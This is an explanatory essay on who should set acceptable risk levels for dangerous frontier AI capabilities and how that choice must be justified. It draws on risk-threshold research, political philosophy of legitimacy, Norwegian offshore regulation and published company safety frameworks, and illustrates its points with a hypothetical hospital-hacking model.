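# Who should set the acceptable risk level for dangerous AI capabilities, and how the decision must be justified

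## Acceptable risk, capability thresholds and public justification: the basic concepts

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Some of their abilities could do serious damage if misused, such as finding flaws in computer networks or explaining how to make a pathogen. Since 2023, several of the companies that build these models have published dangerous-capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company promises extra safeguards, a delay or a halt. Any such threshold rests on a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. Who should make that judgement, and what they owe the people it affects, are questions of political philosophy as well as engineering. Aviation and nuclear regulators have dealt with versions of these questions for decades.

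In a hypothetical case, a developer has trained a model that is unusually good at breaking into the old networked software that a country's hospitals run. Hospital security staff could use it to find and fix vulnerabilities, but criminals could use it to lock patient records and demand a ransom. The developer can release the model with or without conditions, or withhold it.

If the company releases the model, it accepts some risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies taking such decisions necessarily accept some level of risk, even though they do not appear to have clear limits on what they will accept. An executive who approves the hospital model because the danger seems small has also picked a level, but nobody can check it afterwards because she hasn't written it down.

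### Risk and the kinds of threshold

Risk here means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. To estimate it, a developer needs a risk model, a step-by-step account of how a capability could lead to harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sketches one for ransomware, in which criminals use AI to harvest email addresses, generate malware and write convincing phishing messages. Each step takes less skill and time with AI, so both the number of attacks and their success rate can rise.

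Here is the hospital example with made-up numbers. Without the model, gangs attempt 200 attacks a year and 5% succeed, so 10 hospitals lose their systems. With the model, they attempt 250 and 8% succeed, so 20 hospitals lose their systems. If one in ten successful attacks delays treatment badly enough to kill a patient, releasing the model adds one expected death a year.

The ten extra attacks are the model's marginal risk, the risk it adds to a stated baseline. Suppose the developer adds safeguards, such as refusing suspicious requests and vetting customers, and these prevent eight of the ten. The residual risk, which is what remains after safeguards, is twelve successful attacks a year, and the release adds one expected death every five years. The choice of baseline matters because if the next developer measures from twelve and also adds two, its model looks just as harmless, but after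 five such releases in all the total is back at twenty. Ziosi and colleagues warn of this unnoticed build-up because developers already use different baselines: human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's.

A threshold is a point, fixed in advance, beyond which somebody has to do something more. The main kinds differ in what they measure.

| Kind | What it measures | Main use | Hospital example |
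|---|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | Likelihood and severity of harm | States the acceptable risk level as a limit, and helps to set capability thresholds | No release that adds more than one expected death every ten years |
| Capability threshold | Dangerous ability in the model | Triggers extra safeguards, a delay or a halt | The model can break into a replica hospital network without expert help |
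| Compute threshold | Computation used in training | Picks out models for further scrutiny | Every model above a set amount of computation gets a hacking test |
| Red line | An ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards | Stops development or use | The model can spread unaided from one hospital network to the next |

The release would not meet the limit in the first row, even with its safeguards. Other industries use limits of this sort. Koessler and colleagues report that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

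Nobody can yet estimate the probabilities reliably, which is a fair reason for AI companies not to simply copy this approach. Capabilities are easier to test. A developer can test this week whether its model can attack a replica network, but it can't observe how many gangs will want to use the model next year. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

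The same model is more dangerous when there are many gangs and hospitals have not updated their software, but a capability threshold reflects neither condition. Ziosi and colleagues object that current thresholds mostly capture the possibility of harm and often neglect such conditions, which makes the attached safeguards harder to justify and calibrate.

Training computation is an even poorer guide. The EU AI Act classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) as posing systemic risk, and puts stricter duties on their providers. Two models just above that line may differ completely in the harm they could do to a hospital. Koessler and colleagues would use training computation only as a first filter.

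These terms do not have settled meanings. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI used "risk thresholds" for what this section calls capability thresholds. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) define a capability threshold as a capability together with adequate safeguards, but acknowledge that others mean the capability alone. They also note that "red line" has no universally accepted definition.

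### Fact, value and authority

Whoever sets one of these thresholds answers three questions at once. One is the factual question of how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. For example, a few years of incident data could show that the claim that the success rate of attacks rises from 5% to 8% is wrong.

Whether one expected death every five years is tolerable is a question of value that we can't settle with incident data. Koessler and colleagues break it into trade-offs: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to deal with uncertainty about all of these. In the hospital case, the benefits include the attacks that security staff prevent because they have the model too, and someone who leaves those out will reach a different answer from the same death toll.

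Someone must also have the authority to set the threshold for everyone, including people who would have set it differently, since a patient can't have her own threshold. Ziosi and colleagues note that in US aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, not individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

Fact and value are harder to separate than this suggests. According to Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Risk* (2013), many risk assessments contain moral values that someone should identify and state. The hospital estimate contains at least two moral judgements, though neither would look like one in a spreadsheet. The imaginary analyst counted deaths but not cancelled operations or leaked records. She also measured the risk against a world without the model, rather than one in which a competitor had already released something similar.

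Capability thresholds make the value question even easier to miss. Engineers can agree on a threshold such as "able to break into a replica network without expert help" without ever discussing how many deaths would be too many, even though a model below the threshold may still cause some. In a late 2024 survey of 166 experts by Schuett and colleagues, respondents outside the private sector tended to agree that capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds (a mean of 0.70 on a scale from −2 to 2), while those in the private sector were neutral on average (−0.08).

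Respondents also broadly agreed that thresholds should be justified, but not on how. This may be because a justification can mean evidence for the probability of harm, an argument that the harm is tolerable, or an explanation of why a particular body gets to decide. Providing one of these does not provide the others.

### Correct, accepted, justified, legitimate

A decision about the hospital model is correct if it rests on the right facts and strikes the right balance. Whether people accept the decision is a separate question, which polls can measure. The decision is justified to them if they have good reason to accept it, whether or not they do. Legitimacy is the right to make the decision and enforce it.

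Whether a body has the right to make a decision is a separate question from whether the decision is sound, popular or worth complying with. Suppose a telecoms regulator with no legal power over AI orders the developer to withhold the model. Even if its risk estimates are sound, the public welcomes the order and the developer has good reason to comply, the regulator has no right to give it. A legislature that bans the model after hearings and a proper vote does have the right to decide, even if it decides wrongly because its risk estimate was ten times too high.

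In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue that scholars often confuse the legitimacy of software that decides matters such as bail or university admission with its accuracy, fairness or public support. Public support is weak evidence of legitimacy, since Volkswagen and Enron had good reputations until their misconduct came out. Competence doesn't give anyone the right to decide either. You may be far better than your friend at managing your friend's money, but that doesn't entitle you to manage it. Even a good decision can come from a body with no right to rule. South Africa's apartheid government was right to enforce the law against murder, but it was still illegitimate.

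The example of the friend's money is awkward for AI developers, whose best claim to set thresholds is that they know their models better than anyone else. But not every philosopher would accept the conclusion Stone and Mittelstadt draw from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes the view of the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. He holds that the normal way to show that someone has authority over you is to show that you would act better on the reasons that already apply to you by following their directives than by relying on your own judgement. On this view, knowing more can help to justify a right to decide. A hospital director who can't read attack code would probably do well to defer to a competent tester on how many attacks to expect. It is much less clear that she should defer on how many are tolerable, because the tester has no special knowledge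 of that. So even on Raz's view, technical expertise seems to support authority over the estimate but not over the acceptable level of risk.

### Public justification and reasonable disagreement

Public justification is the requirement that a coercive rule be supported by reasons that the people bound by it can accept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*, a coercive law L is justified in a public P exactly when every member i has some reason R_i that suffices for i to endorse L. On this version, the reasons may differ from person to person, though many theorists insist on shared ones. A nurse might back a restriction on the hospital model because it protects patients, and an insurer because it keeps claims down. A reason suffices only if nothing defeats it. Everybody may want to protect hospitals, but a ban could still fail the test if vetting customers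 would protect them just as well. Theorists ask what each person would have reason to endorse with better information and better reasoning, rather than what people actually agree to, since people withhold agreement out of stubbornness or confusion. John Rawls, the philosopher most closely associated with the idea, made public justification a condition of legitimacy.

The requirement is hard to meet because some disagreements persist even among informed people who reason competently and in good faith. These are called reasonable disagreements. Rawls traced them to the complexity of moral and political questions and to the different experiences that people bring to them. For example, the head of an emergency ward and the head of hospital network security may both accept the figure of one death in five years. The ward head thinks that no company may put patients at risk for the sake of a product,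 while the security head thinks that the model will save more patients than it kills and that keeping it from defenders would be reckless. Better data might narrow their disagreement, but even if they agreed on every number, they could still disagree about what a company may do to people who never asked for its product. A sales director who disputes the figure to protect his bonus is not disagreeing in good faith, so nobody has to give his objection the same weight. Stone and Mittelstadt list acceptable levels of risk among the questions on which they expect reasonable people to differ.

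### Two acts that need justifying

A restriction is any rule or order that stops, delays, limits or sets conditions on the development or release of a model. A state that imposes one coerces the developer and takes a tool away from the security staff who wanted it. Many theorists of public justification also accept a presumption against coercion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Liberty Principle. The philosopher Stanley Benn wrote that "the burden of justification falls on the interferer".

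The patients could say that the developer is the one interfering. Stone and Mittelstadt define power as the ability to unilaterally make decisions that affect other people's interests, and they hold both states and private firms to account for it. A developer that releases the hospital model has that ability. It can't easily appeal to consent, because consent requires that people know what they are agreeing to and have a reasonable alternative, and a patient in an ambulance has neither.

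A rule against ever imposing a risk without permission would be too strict. It would forbid almost everything, including driving to work, which endangers pedestrians. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. One reply is that people have a right to be safe from risk, but that this right can be overridden when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that also benefits them. By that standard, it matters who gets the model and when. Patients at a large hospital whose security team receives it a month early may benefit overall, while patients at a small clinic with no security team bear the added risk without any benefit in return.

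A defender of the developer can reply that public justification in the strict sense applies to coercion, and that releasing a product coerces nobody. Some theorists extend the requirement to moral demands or to what they call structural coercion, but others dispute the extension. On the narrower reading, a release needs only an ordinary moral defence, whereas a ban needs a justification that every reasonable person has sufficient reason to endorse.

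Which reading is right matters a good deal because some outcome, the default, occurs even when justification fails. If only restrictions face the strict test and none passes it, the model goes on sale and the patients carry the risk. If exposing the public has to pass the same test, release and restriction can both fail, but the model will still be either on the market or off it.

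## Who should set the acceptable risk level

Developers of the most capable AI models have mostly decided for themselves how much risk is acceptable. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) object that these are risks to everyone, and that private companies must not be the only ones to judge what is "safe enough".

Other candidates for setting the level are a regulator, a legislature, a body of experts, a panel representing several interests, an international body, and a citizens' assembly, in which ordinary people chosen by lot hear evidence and deliberate. The comparison depends on what each candidate knows, what it stands to gain or lose, who can overrule or remove it, and whether it can decide before the next model arrives. The table gives rough judgements about the typical case.

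| Candidate | Knowledge | Incentives | Accountability | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Best on its own models | Earns from release, bears part of the harm | Owners and customers; courts, usually after the harm | Days |
| Regulator | Depends on staff and access to models | Takes the blame for disasters; industry lobbies it | Legislature and courts | Months |
| Legislature | Little technical knowledge | The next election | Voters | Years |
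| Expert body | Strong on estimates | Reputation, sometimes industry funding | Weak, unless somebody can dismiss the members | Weeks or months |
| Panel of interests | Broad but uneven | Members defend their own side | Members answer to their own organisations | Months |
| Citizens' assembly | Whatever members learn from briefings | Members have no seat or salary to protect | None once it disbands | Months |
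| International body | Depends on what states and companies share | Counts harm abroad, but states bargain | Remote from voters | Years |

### Why a developer's own limit tends to be loose

Developers often detect emerging risks before anyone else. According to Newman and colleagues, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, released in March 2025, had passed the company's early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google thought a revision might reach the full threshold within months, and brought forward its work on safeguards. A regulator would have needed the same test results to anticipate this.

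The weak point of letting AI developers set the acceptable risk level is their incentives, and the clearest argument about this comes from offshore oil. Norway's petroleum regulations require each operator to write its own "risk acceptance criteria", the industry's name for risk thresholds. In *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities*, Abrahamsen and Aven (2012) examine this practice using expected utility theory, the standard economic account in which a decision-maker weights the value of each outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. They conclude that criteria written by the industry would not in general serve society as a whole, and that the authorities should write the criteria if there are to be any.

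The conclusion holds even if companies are careful and honest. An accident often harms society more than it harms the company, and a company that calculates its own risk correctly will still leave out the harm to other people.

A simple model, which is an illustration and not Abrahamsen and Aven's own derivation, gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose that spending x on safety leaves a probability p(x) = p₀·exp(−kx) of an accident that costs L. Here p₀ is the probability with no spending at all, and k measures how well the spending works. Somebody who pays for both the safeguards and the accident wants to minimise

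x + p₀·exp(−kx)·L.

Setting the derivative to zero gives k·p₀·exp(−kx)·L = 1, which means that the last dollar of safety spending prevents one dollar of expected loss. The remaining probability is then 1/(kL). This assumes that the first dollar is worth spending, which holds when k·p₀·L is greater than 1. A company that bears only a share s of the loss replaces L with sL, so it accepts a probability of 1/(ksL). If it bears 1% of the loss, it accepts 100 times as much risk as a company that bears all of it.

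As an example with made-up numbers, suppose that criminals could use the hospital model to shut down hospitals across the country, causing $10 billion in losses. Without safeguards, the probability of this attack is 20%, and each $10 million spent on safeguards cuts the remaining probability by about 63% (k is 1 per $10 million).

| Safety spending | Remaining probability | Expected loss | Total cost to society |
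|---|---|---|---|
| $7 million | 10% | $1,000 million | $1,007 million |
| $30 million | 1% | $100 million | $130 million |
| $53 million | 0.1% | $10 million | $63 million |
| $76 million | 0.01% | $1 million | $77 million |

Someone who bears the whole loss spends $53 million on safeguards, but a company that bears 1% of it spends $7 million, because its own expected loss at that level of spending is only $10 million. The company saves $46 million, while the expected loss to everyone else rises by about $980 million.

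The 1% is an assumption, and a company's real share could be much higher. A developer would lose customers and face lawsuits if attackers used its model to shut down a country's hospitals. If the law made it pay for all the harm, its share would be 100% and the bias would disappear without any authority setting a level. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so one worth $1 billion can lose at most a tenth of the damage in this example. It may lose nothing if the victims can't prove which model the attackers used. If a catastrophe destroyed both the company and the courts, victims couldn't collect any compensation.

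The model also leaves out the benefits of release, which developers don't fully capture either. Suppose the hospital developer collects 5% of the benefit to society and bears 1% of the harm. When it decides whether to release at all, it will tolerate five times the risk that society should, rather than a hundred times. If its share of the benefit were smaller than its share of the harm, it would be too cautious. The argument is therefore strong on how much developers will spend on safeguards, but weaker on whether they will release too much.

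### Norway and the UK

Norwegian offshore operators have worked with risk acceptance criteria for four decades, so their record is an obvious place to look for evidence. They must write their own criteria under the principle of internal control, which gives the operator full responsibility for identifying hazards and keeping them under control. Abrahamsen and Aven contrast this with the UK, one of their examples of the common arrangement in which the authorities write the criteria.

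The contrast is smaller in practice, because Norwegian law also requires operators to keep reducing risk, and the regulations already set some numerical limits, such as one in 10,000, for particular safety functions. Companies in Norway therefore write most of the criteria, but not all of them.

Norway's regulator, the Petroleum Safety Authority (now called Havtil), has had doubts about this system for some time. When it commissioned a review in 2020, it complained that many risk analyses only checked a platform against criteria it obviously met. It said companies were using the analyses for "trivial" verification when they could have used them to understand and reduce risk. The resulting report, *Bruk av risikoakseptkriterier* ("Use of risk acceptance criteria") (Abrahamsen, Aven and colleagues, 2020), finds that society will often put more weight on safety than companies do, because accidents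 often cost society more. One implication, according to the report, is that society must make clear what the minimum level of safety is. Gerhard Ersdal, who works for the regulator, puts it more bluntly in *The regulation of the future without risk acceptance criteria?*, a slide presentation of the findings, where he says that weak criteria are the right choice from a business perspective.

All of this fits the model above, but it isn't independent confirmation, because Abrahamsen and Aven helped write both the review and the original argument. Results far inside the limits could mean that the limits are loose or that the platforms are very safe. Haugen (2021), in *Refleksjoner fra en praktiker i akademia* ("Reflections from a practitioner in academia"), points out that offshore safety has improved greatly in the 40 years since Norway introduced the criteria. So many other things improved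 at the same time that nobody necessarily knows what worked. The Norwegian record supports the claim about incentives, but it doesn't show that operators' own criteria have made platforms more dangerous than British ones.

Abrahamsen and colleagues conclude that numerical upper limits suit only activities that people already understand fairly well, a finding that may matter more for AI. Under Ersdal's test, knowledge is strong if different teams of analysts get the same result when each chooses its own methods and data, and medium if they agree only when the methods and data are prescribed. Where knowledge is weak, an analysis can give some insight into the risk and help compare options, but it can't show whether the risk is below a limit. Estimates of how many criminals will use a new model to attack hospitals surely rest on weak knowledge. If an authority set the number for such a risk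 instead of the developer, it would have better incentives, but the number would be no easier to check.

For less familiar activities, the review suggests a qualitative criterion. The company would have to argue that the risk is no higher than the level already established in the industry, taking into account the state of knowledge and how well the system would cope with surprises. This may work on an oil platform, but in frontier AI the developers' earlier releases set the current level, so developers would again be deciding how much risk is acceptable. Risk could also build up unnoticed from one baseline to the next, as in the example of five successive hospital models.

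The regulator has not settled on a replacement. *Risikoakseptkriterier* ("Risk acceptance criteria"; Aven, Metcalfe and colleagues, 2023) sets out four options. The authority could stop requiring criteria and regulate how companies manage risk, or it could write a few criteria itself. It could also leave the job with operators but make them justify the form and level of each criterion. Under the strictest option, the authority would dictate the level of companies' criteria and tighten it over time. That idea came from another consultancy, Preventor, which wrote its report on its own initiative, according to Havtil's *Use of risk acceptance criteria*. An operator would submit its criteria with its plan for developing an oil field, and the authorities could refuse the plan if the criteria were too lax.

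Havtil's 2024 summary of this work reports only that all four approaches have advantages and disadvantages. Proactima's *Fremtidens regelverk uten risikoakseptkriterier?* (2021) ("The regulations of the future without risk acceptance criteria?") had already warned that a clear recommendation would take considerably more study. Ersdal adds that the authorities can choose a regime but have only limited control over how companies respond, and that common practice will probably continue much as before whichever regime they choose. An AI regulator could have the same problem if it published a risk level and developers kept using their existing tests.

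### Regulators and the case against a licensing body

A regulator usually knows less about an AI system than its developer does, but even a large gap in knowledge can do less damage than a large gap between the developer's incentives and society's. How much the missing knowledge matters depends on the task. In the model above, the best remaining probability, 1/(kL), depends on the size of the loss and on how well safeguards work, but not on how dangerous the system was to begin with. If an authority underestimates the effect of safeguards tenfold, it will set the limit at 1%, which costs society $67 million. If it overestimates the effect tenfold, it will set the limit at 0.01%, which costs $14 million. The company's well-informed choice of 10% costs $944 million.

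That calculation makes the regulator look better than it is, for two reasons. It includes only safety spending and accidents, so it omits the harm of keeping a useful tool from hospital security staff for a year. It also leaves out the regulator's own incentives. An official who takes the blame for every attack, and gets no credit for the attacks that defenders prevent, has reason to choose the last row of the table or to ban the model outright.

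Dean Ball, who helped draft the US government's AI Action Plan of 2025, has a broader objection. He wrote *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* in April 2026, after Anthropic announced a model called Mythos and said that its hacking abilities made it too dangerous to release generally. In it, he considers a licensing body like the one that approves medicines in the US. He doubts that a single body could deal with all the risks of a general-purpose technology, and he expects both the AI industry and groups opposed to AI to put political pressure on it. Above all, he thinks licensing would concentrate too much power over such a fundamental technology.

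Ball also wants oversight of developers. He proposes national transparency rules for the most serious risks, government testing for threats to national security, and a network of private organisations that inspect the biggest developers and check their claims about safeguards.

He has a point about scope. Newman and colleagues, who favour outside control, recommend thresholds in eight categories, from weapons and cyberattacks to discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. One office is unlikely to be good at all eight. A body that set levels for only two or three kinds of catastrophe would have a more manageable job, though it would face constant demands to add more.

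Newman and colleagues answer the worry about power by pointing to food and medicines, where society long ago stopped letting manufacturers be the sole judges of safety. These precedents show that societies can run such bodies, but not that the bodies avoid capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. A better reply to Ball is that power is already concentrated. The hospital developer alone decides what patients across the country must put up with, and those patients can't vote the developer out. Ball's objection is strongest against a single office that does everything, and the public power can be divided by having one body set the level, another test the models, and courts review both.

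Ball's own plan has a gap, because inspection doesn't settle the acceptable risk level. An inspector might confirm that the hospital developer installed every safeguard it promised, even if it had promised the $7 million package that leaves a 10% chance of disaster. Ball could answer that publicity would help, since insurers, customers and legislators can press a company to lower its risk level once they know it. They may well do so, but the developer would still choose the level. The inspectors would also need funding from outside the companies they inspect. Newman and colleagues make this point about joint industry initiatives, which they are reluctant to call independent because leading developers provide nearly all the funding.

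### Legislatures and the doubt about democracy

An elected legislature has the best claim to speak for both patients and security staff, and voters can remove its members. But those voters may be bad at judging rare catastrophes. Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, use this worry to argue against treating democracy as a requirement of justice.

Porter and Gibbons start from Rawls's original position, a thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their place in society. Rawls held that these people would insist on equal political liberty, including an equal vote. Porter and Gibbons reply that these people would also care a great deal about existential risk, which covers human extinction and permanent worldwide oppression. The people choosing must pick principles they would want all earlier generations to have followed,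 and no generation wants its predecessors to have followed principles that threatened its existence.

Porter and Gibbons then describe three defects of democratic decision-making. Voters are ignorant because learning about politics takes effort and a single vote changes almost nothing. They reason badly for the same reason, and also because their own side sometimes punishes them for moderating their views. Politicians favour visible benefits before the next election because the later generations who will be harmed can't vote them out. These defects make it doubtful that democracy always minimises existential risk, so the people in the original position have some reason not to require democracy. They might prefer what Porter and Gibbons call political experimentalism, which allows societies to try at least some non-democratic systems.

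Porter and Gibbons raise a doubt about democracy without claiming to know that it does worse or saying which system would do better. They allow that other considerations, such as the self-respect citizens get from an equal vote, could outweigh the doubt. They compare the situation to betting in a hurry on several races after seeing one horse limp past with three legs in casts. The other horses may be in an even worse state, but the bettor has some reason to doubt that this one will win every race.

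This applies only partly to risk levels for AI. Ignorance is a serious handicap in judging whether the success rate of attacks will rise from 5% to 8%, but less of one in judging whether a death every five years is tolerable, because experts have no special knowledge of what is tolerable. Porter and Gibbons are also writing mostly about distant and improbable events such as asteroid impacts, and they note that people respond better to visible dangers. Some AI risks have become visible. Ball reports that the chair of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury secretary called an urgent meeting of bank leaders after the Mythos announcement.

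The objection that legislatures are short-termist applies better to AI risk. If a legislature delays the hospital model, voters will notice the loss this year, but nobody will notice a catastrophe that didn't happen. But developers are short-termist too, and may look no further ahead than the next release. And unlike the bettor, who can decline to bet, a society with powerful AI models must accept some level of risk, so doubts about the legislature matter only if another candidate is less doubtful. At most, they support giving the decision to an agency whose members serve fixed terms and don't face elections, under a law that the legislature can amend. This arrangement would still be democratic, because everyone's vote would remain equal.

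### Panels, assemblies and international bodies

AI policy experts mostly want several groups to share the job of setting the acceptable risk level. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mainly wealthy democracies, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, ran the survey by Schuett and colleagues mentioned earlier. Between mid-September and mid-October 2024, they invited 379 people, of whom 268 belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 were AI researchers from outside it. The 166 who took part rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and 126 to 128 of them answered each item on who should set thresholds.

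| Who should set thresholds | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society, affected people and others | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The statement that companies alone should set thresholds scored lowest in the survey. Respondents disliked that arrangement even as a temporary measure, probably because they agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay below them (1.44). They still wanted companies to have a say. Company input scored 1.12, slightly above input from the people most affected (1.04) and well above input from the general public (0.66).

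These figures are weaker evidence for panels than they look. Most of the people invited belonged to a network of people from government, business, academia and civil society that advises the OECD, and people who join such networks probably favor panels. About two-thirds of respondents came from the US, the UK, France and Canada. The items covered thresholds in general, so someone who wanted a panel to decide which hacking tests matter could agree without wanting it to decide how many deaths are tolerable. The statement about panels also left out difficult details, such as who picks the members and what happens when they can't agree. Schuett and colleagues call for a structured process for creating the panels and describe their results as suggestive rather than authoritative.

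On a panel for the hospital model, the developer, an insurer, a patients' group and a security association would each defend their own position. This helps identify what is at stake, because the patients' group will ask about cancelled operations even if the analyst forgot them. The panel is less useful for reaching a decision, because under majority voting whoever chose the members largely determines the result, and under a unanimity rule the developer has a veto.

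A citizens' assembly avoids some of this because its members don't answer to an organisation or face re-election. Porter and Gibbons cite the philosopher Alexander Guerrero, who argues that powerful interests often capture elected officials and proposes choosing lawmakers by lottery instead. Some of the survey's respondents worried that the public lacks the technical knowledge to give meaningful input. Unlike ordinary voters, assembly members can spend several weekends hearing witnesses, but their conclusions then depend heavily on who selects those witnesses.

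One reason to let an assembly decide is the hope that it might get the answer right more often than experts would. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, discuss a similar hope about the values that developers build into AI systems. It rests on Condorcet's jury theorem, according to which the majority of a large group is very likely to be right if its members judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. For example, if 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right, their majority is right about 98% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority is right about 2% of the time. But members of an assembly who have all listened to the same witnesses do not judge independently. Steingrüber and Baum add that experts could vote among themselves and claim the same advantage. The theorem also assumes that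 there is a right answer, and people may doubt that there is one about how many deaths are acceptable.

Steingrüber and Baum find more promise in an argument for giving affected people a say that doesn't depend on better results. Where reasonable people disagree about values, an expert who imposes a value on others can't defend doing so by showing that the value is correct. Giving the affected people a say might provide a political justification where a theoretical one is missing. Steingrüber and Baum consider the argument incomplete, because its supporters still have to show that the imposition is really coercive, that the coercion is illegitimate, that a democratic procedure would make it legitimate and that experts couldn't do so themselves. Applied to risk, the argument counts against letting an expert body choose the acceptable level by itself, but not against letting it estimate how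 many patients will die.

Any of these bodies, if purely national, would still have the problem that Abrahamsen and Aven found in companies. Suppose that one country would suffer a tenth of the worldwide damage from a model developed there. If its authority counts only the harm to its own citizens, it will accept ten times the risk that would be best for the world, by the same formula as before. The reason for moving the decision from companies to states is therefore also a reason for moving it from states to an international body. Respondents to the survey wanted input from intergovernmental organisations (1.19) and similar thresholds across countries (1.14), though none of the five options in the table would have let an international body decide. Such a body would probably be slow, and states that disliked the risk level it set could ignore it unless they had agreed to some means of enforcement.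 It could instead set only a minimum standard that countries may exceed. People who are not yet born would bear much of the loss from an existential catastrophe, but they can't sit on even an international body.

### Letting experts estimate and a public body decide

One compromise is for experts to estimate the risk and a body that answers to the public to set the acceptable level. Steingrüber and Baum describe several such hybrids for AI values. Experts might handle some steps and the public others, or the public might list the considerations that matter and experts add any it missed. In the hospital case, testers would report how many extra deaths to expect, and an agency acting under a statute would set the maximum acceptable number.

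This division also makes decisions faster. The agency can set a risk level every few years and let testers apply it to each release, much as an aviation authority doesn't reconsider acceptable crash rates for every new aircraft.

Even if the agency sets the limit, the risk estimate can decide whether a release is acceptable. Suppose the agency allows one extra death every ten years. The developer's analyst predicts one every twelve years, and an outside tester predicts one every four. By Ersdal's test this is a case of weak knowledge, and both may be competent and honest. The release meets the limit on the first estimate but not the second, so whoever chooses the analyst in effect chooses the outcome. The estimate also contains moral judgements, as the hospital analyst's did.

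As well as setting a number, the public body should therefore say in advance which harms count, what baseline to use, who makes the estimate and what to do when estimates differ. Newman and colleagues recommend margins of safety to allow for uncertainty, and choosing the size of the margin is also a decision about how much risk to accept. Experts can advise on all of these choices, but if they make them alone, they take over much of the public body's job.

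The body also needs to know what safety costs before it can choose a sensible level. Insisting on 0.01% makes little sense without asking whether that takes $76 million or $76 billion. The body would do better to ask the experts for a table like the earlier one, showing the cost and remaining risk of each set of safeguards, and then choose a row. It need not choose the row with the lowest total cost, because that total counts a death as a sum of money like any other, and the public might reasonably pay $14 million more in total to reduce the risk from 0.1% to 0.01%.

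The developer has to supply much of the information for such a menu, and it gains if the safeguards look weak. If it convinces the public body that they work only a tenth as well as they do, the body will calculate a limit of 1% when the correct limit is 0.1%. The best protection is probably a second set of tests, run by people whom the public body pays and who have enough access to the model to measure for themselves how well the safeguards work.

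## Who sets the level now: company frameworks and the law

As of late 2026, lawmakers have mainly required AI developers to write, publish and follow their own risk limits. This approach is closer to Norway's offshore rules than to Britain's. Publishing limits spread as a practice through a voluntary agreement in Seoul.

### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (ETO AGORA, 2024) calls for each company to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. According to a UK government press release, the companies also promised that, in the most extreme circumstances, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risk below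 the threshold.

The phrase "deemed intolerable" doesn't specify who decides, and in practice each company decides for itself, with input from its home government "as appropriate". Each company also chooses which harms to count and how much mitigation is adequate. Two signatories could both keep their commitments while one treats the hospital model as intolerable if it adds one death every ten years and the other does so only if it could shut down every hospital in the country.

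Governments seemed ready to take over part of this job. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that 27 countries agreed at the end of the summit to develop shared risk thresholds, including a common view of when a model's capabilities would pose severe risks without safeguards. Two and a half years later, OpenAI was still asking for shared standards. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, the company complains that it increasingly makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable rules.

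### What the company frameworks contain

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is now in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. The company's experts write a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, normally learn of the decision afterwards. But both must approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, measured against other developers' models.

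OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development as well. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes recommendations, but the company's management makes the final decision (The Decoder, *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*).

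Neither company publishes the probability of harm it is willing to accept. OpenAI comes closest to a number in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework defines a risk as systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. But this threshold only determines which harms the company considers. OpenAI promises to keep the risk of such an incident within "acceptable levels" but doesn't say whether that means one chance in ten a year or one in a million. US aviation, by contrast, has a numerical limit on the probability of catastrophic failures.

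A severity cut-off also excludes a lot. The hospital model that causes one expected death every five years would probably fall below it because the deaths would come one at a time, though the version that could shut down hospitals across the country and cause $10 billion in losses would be well above it.

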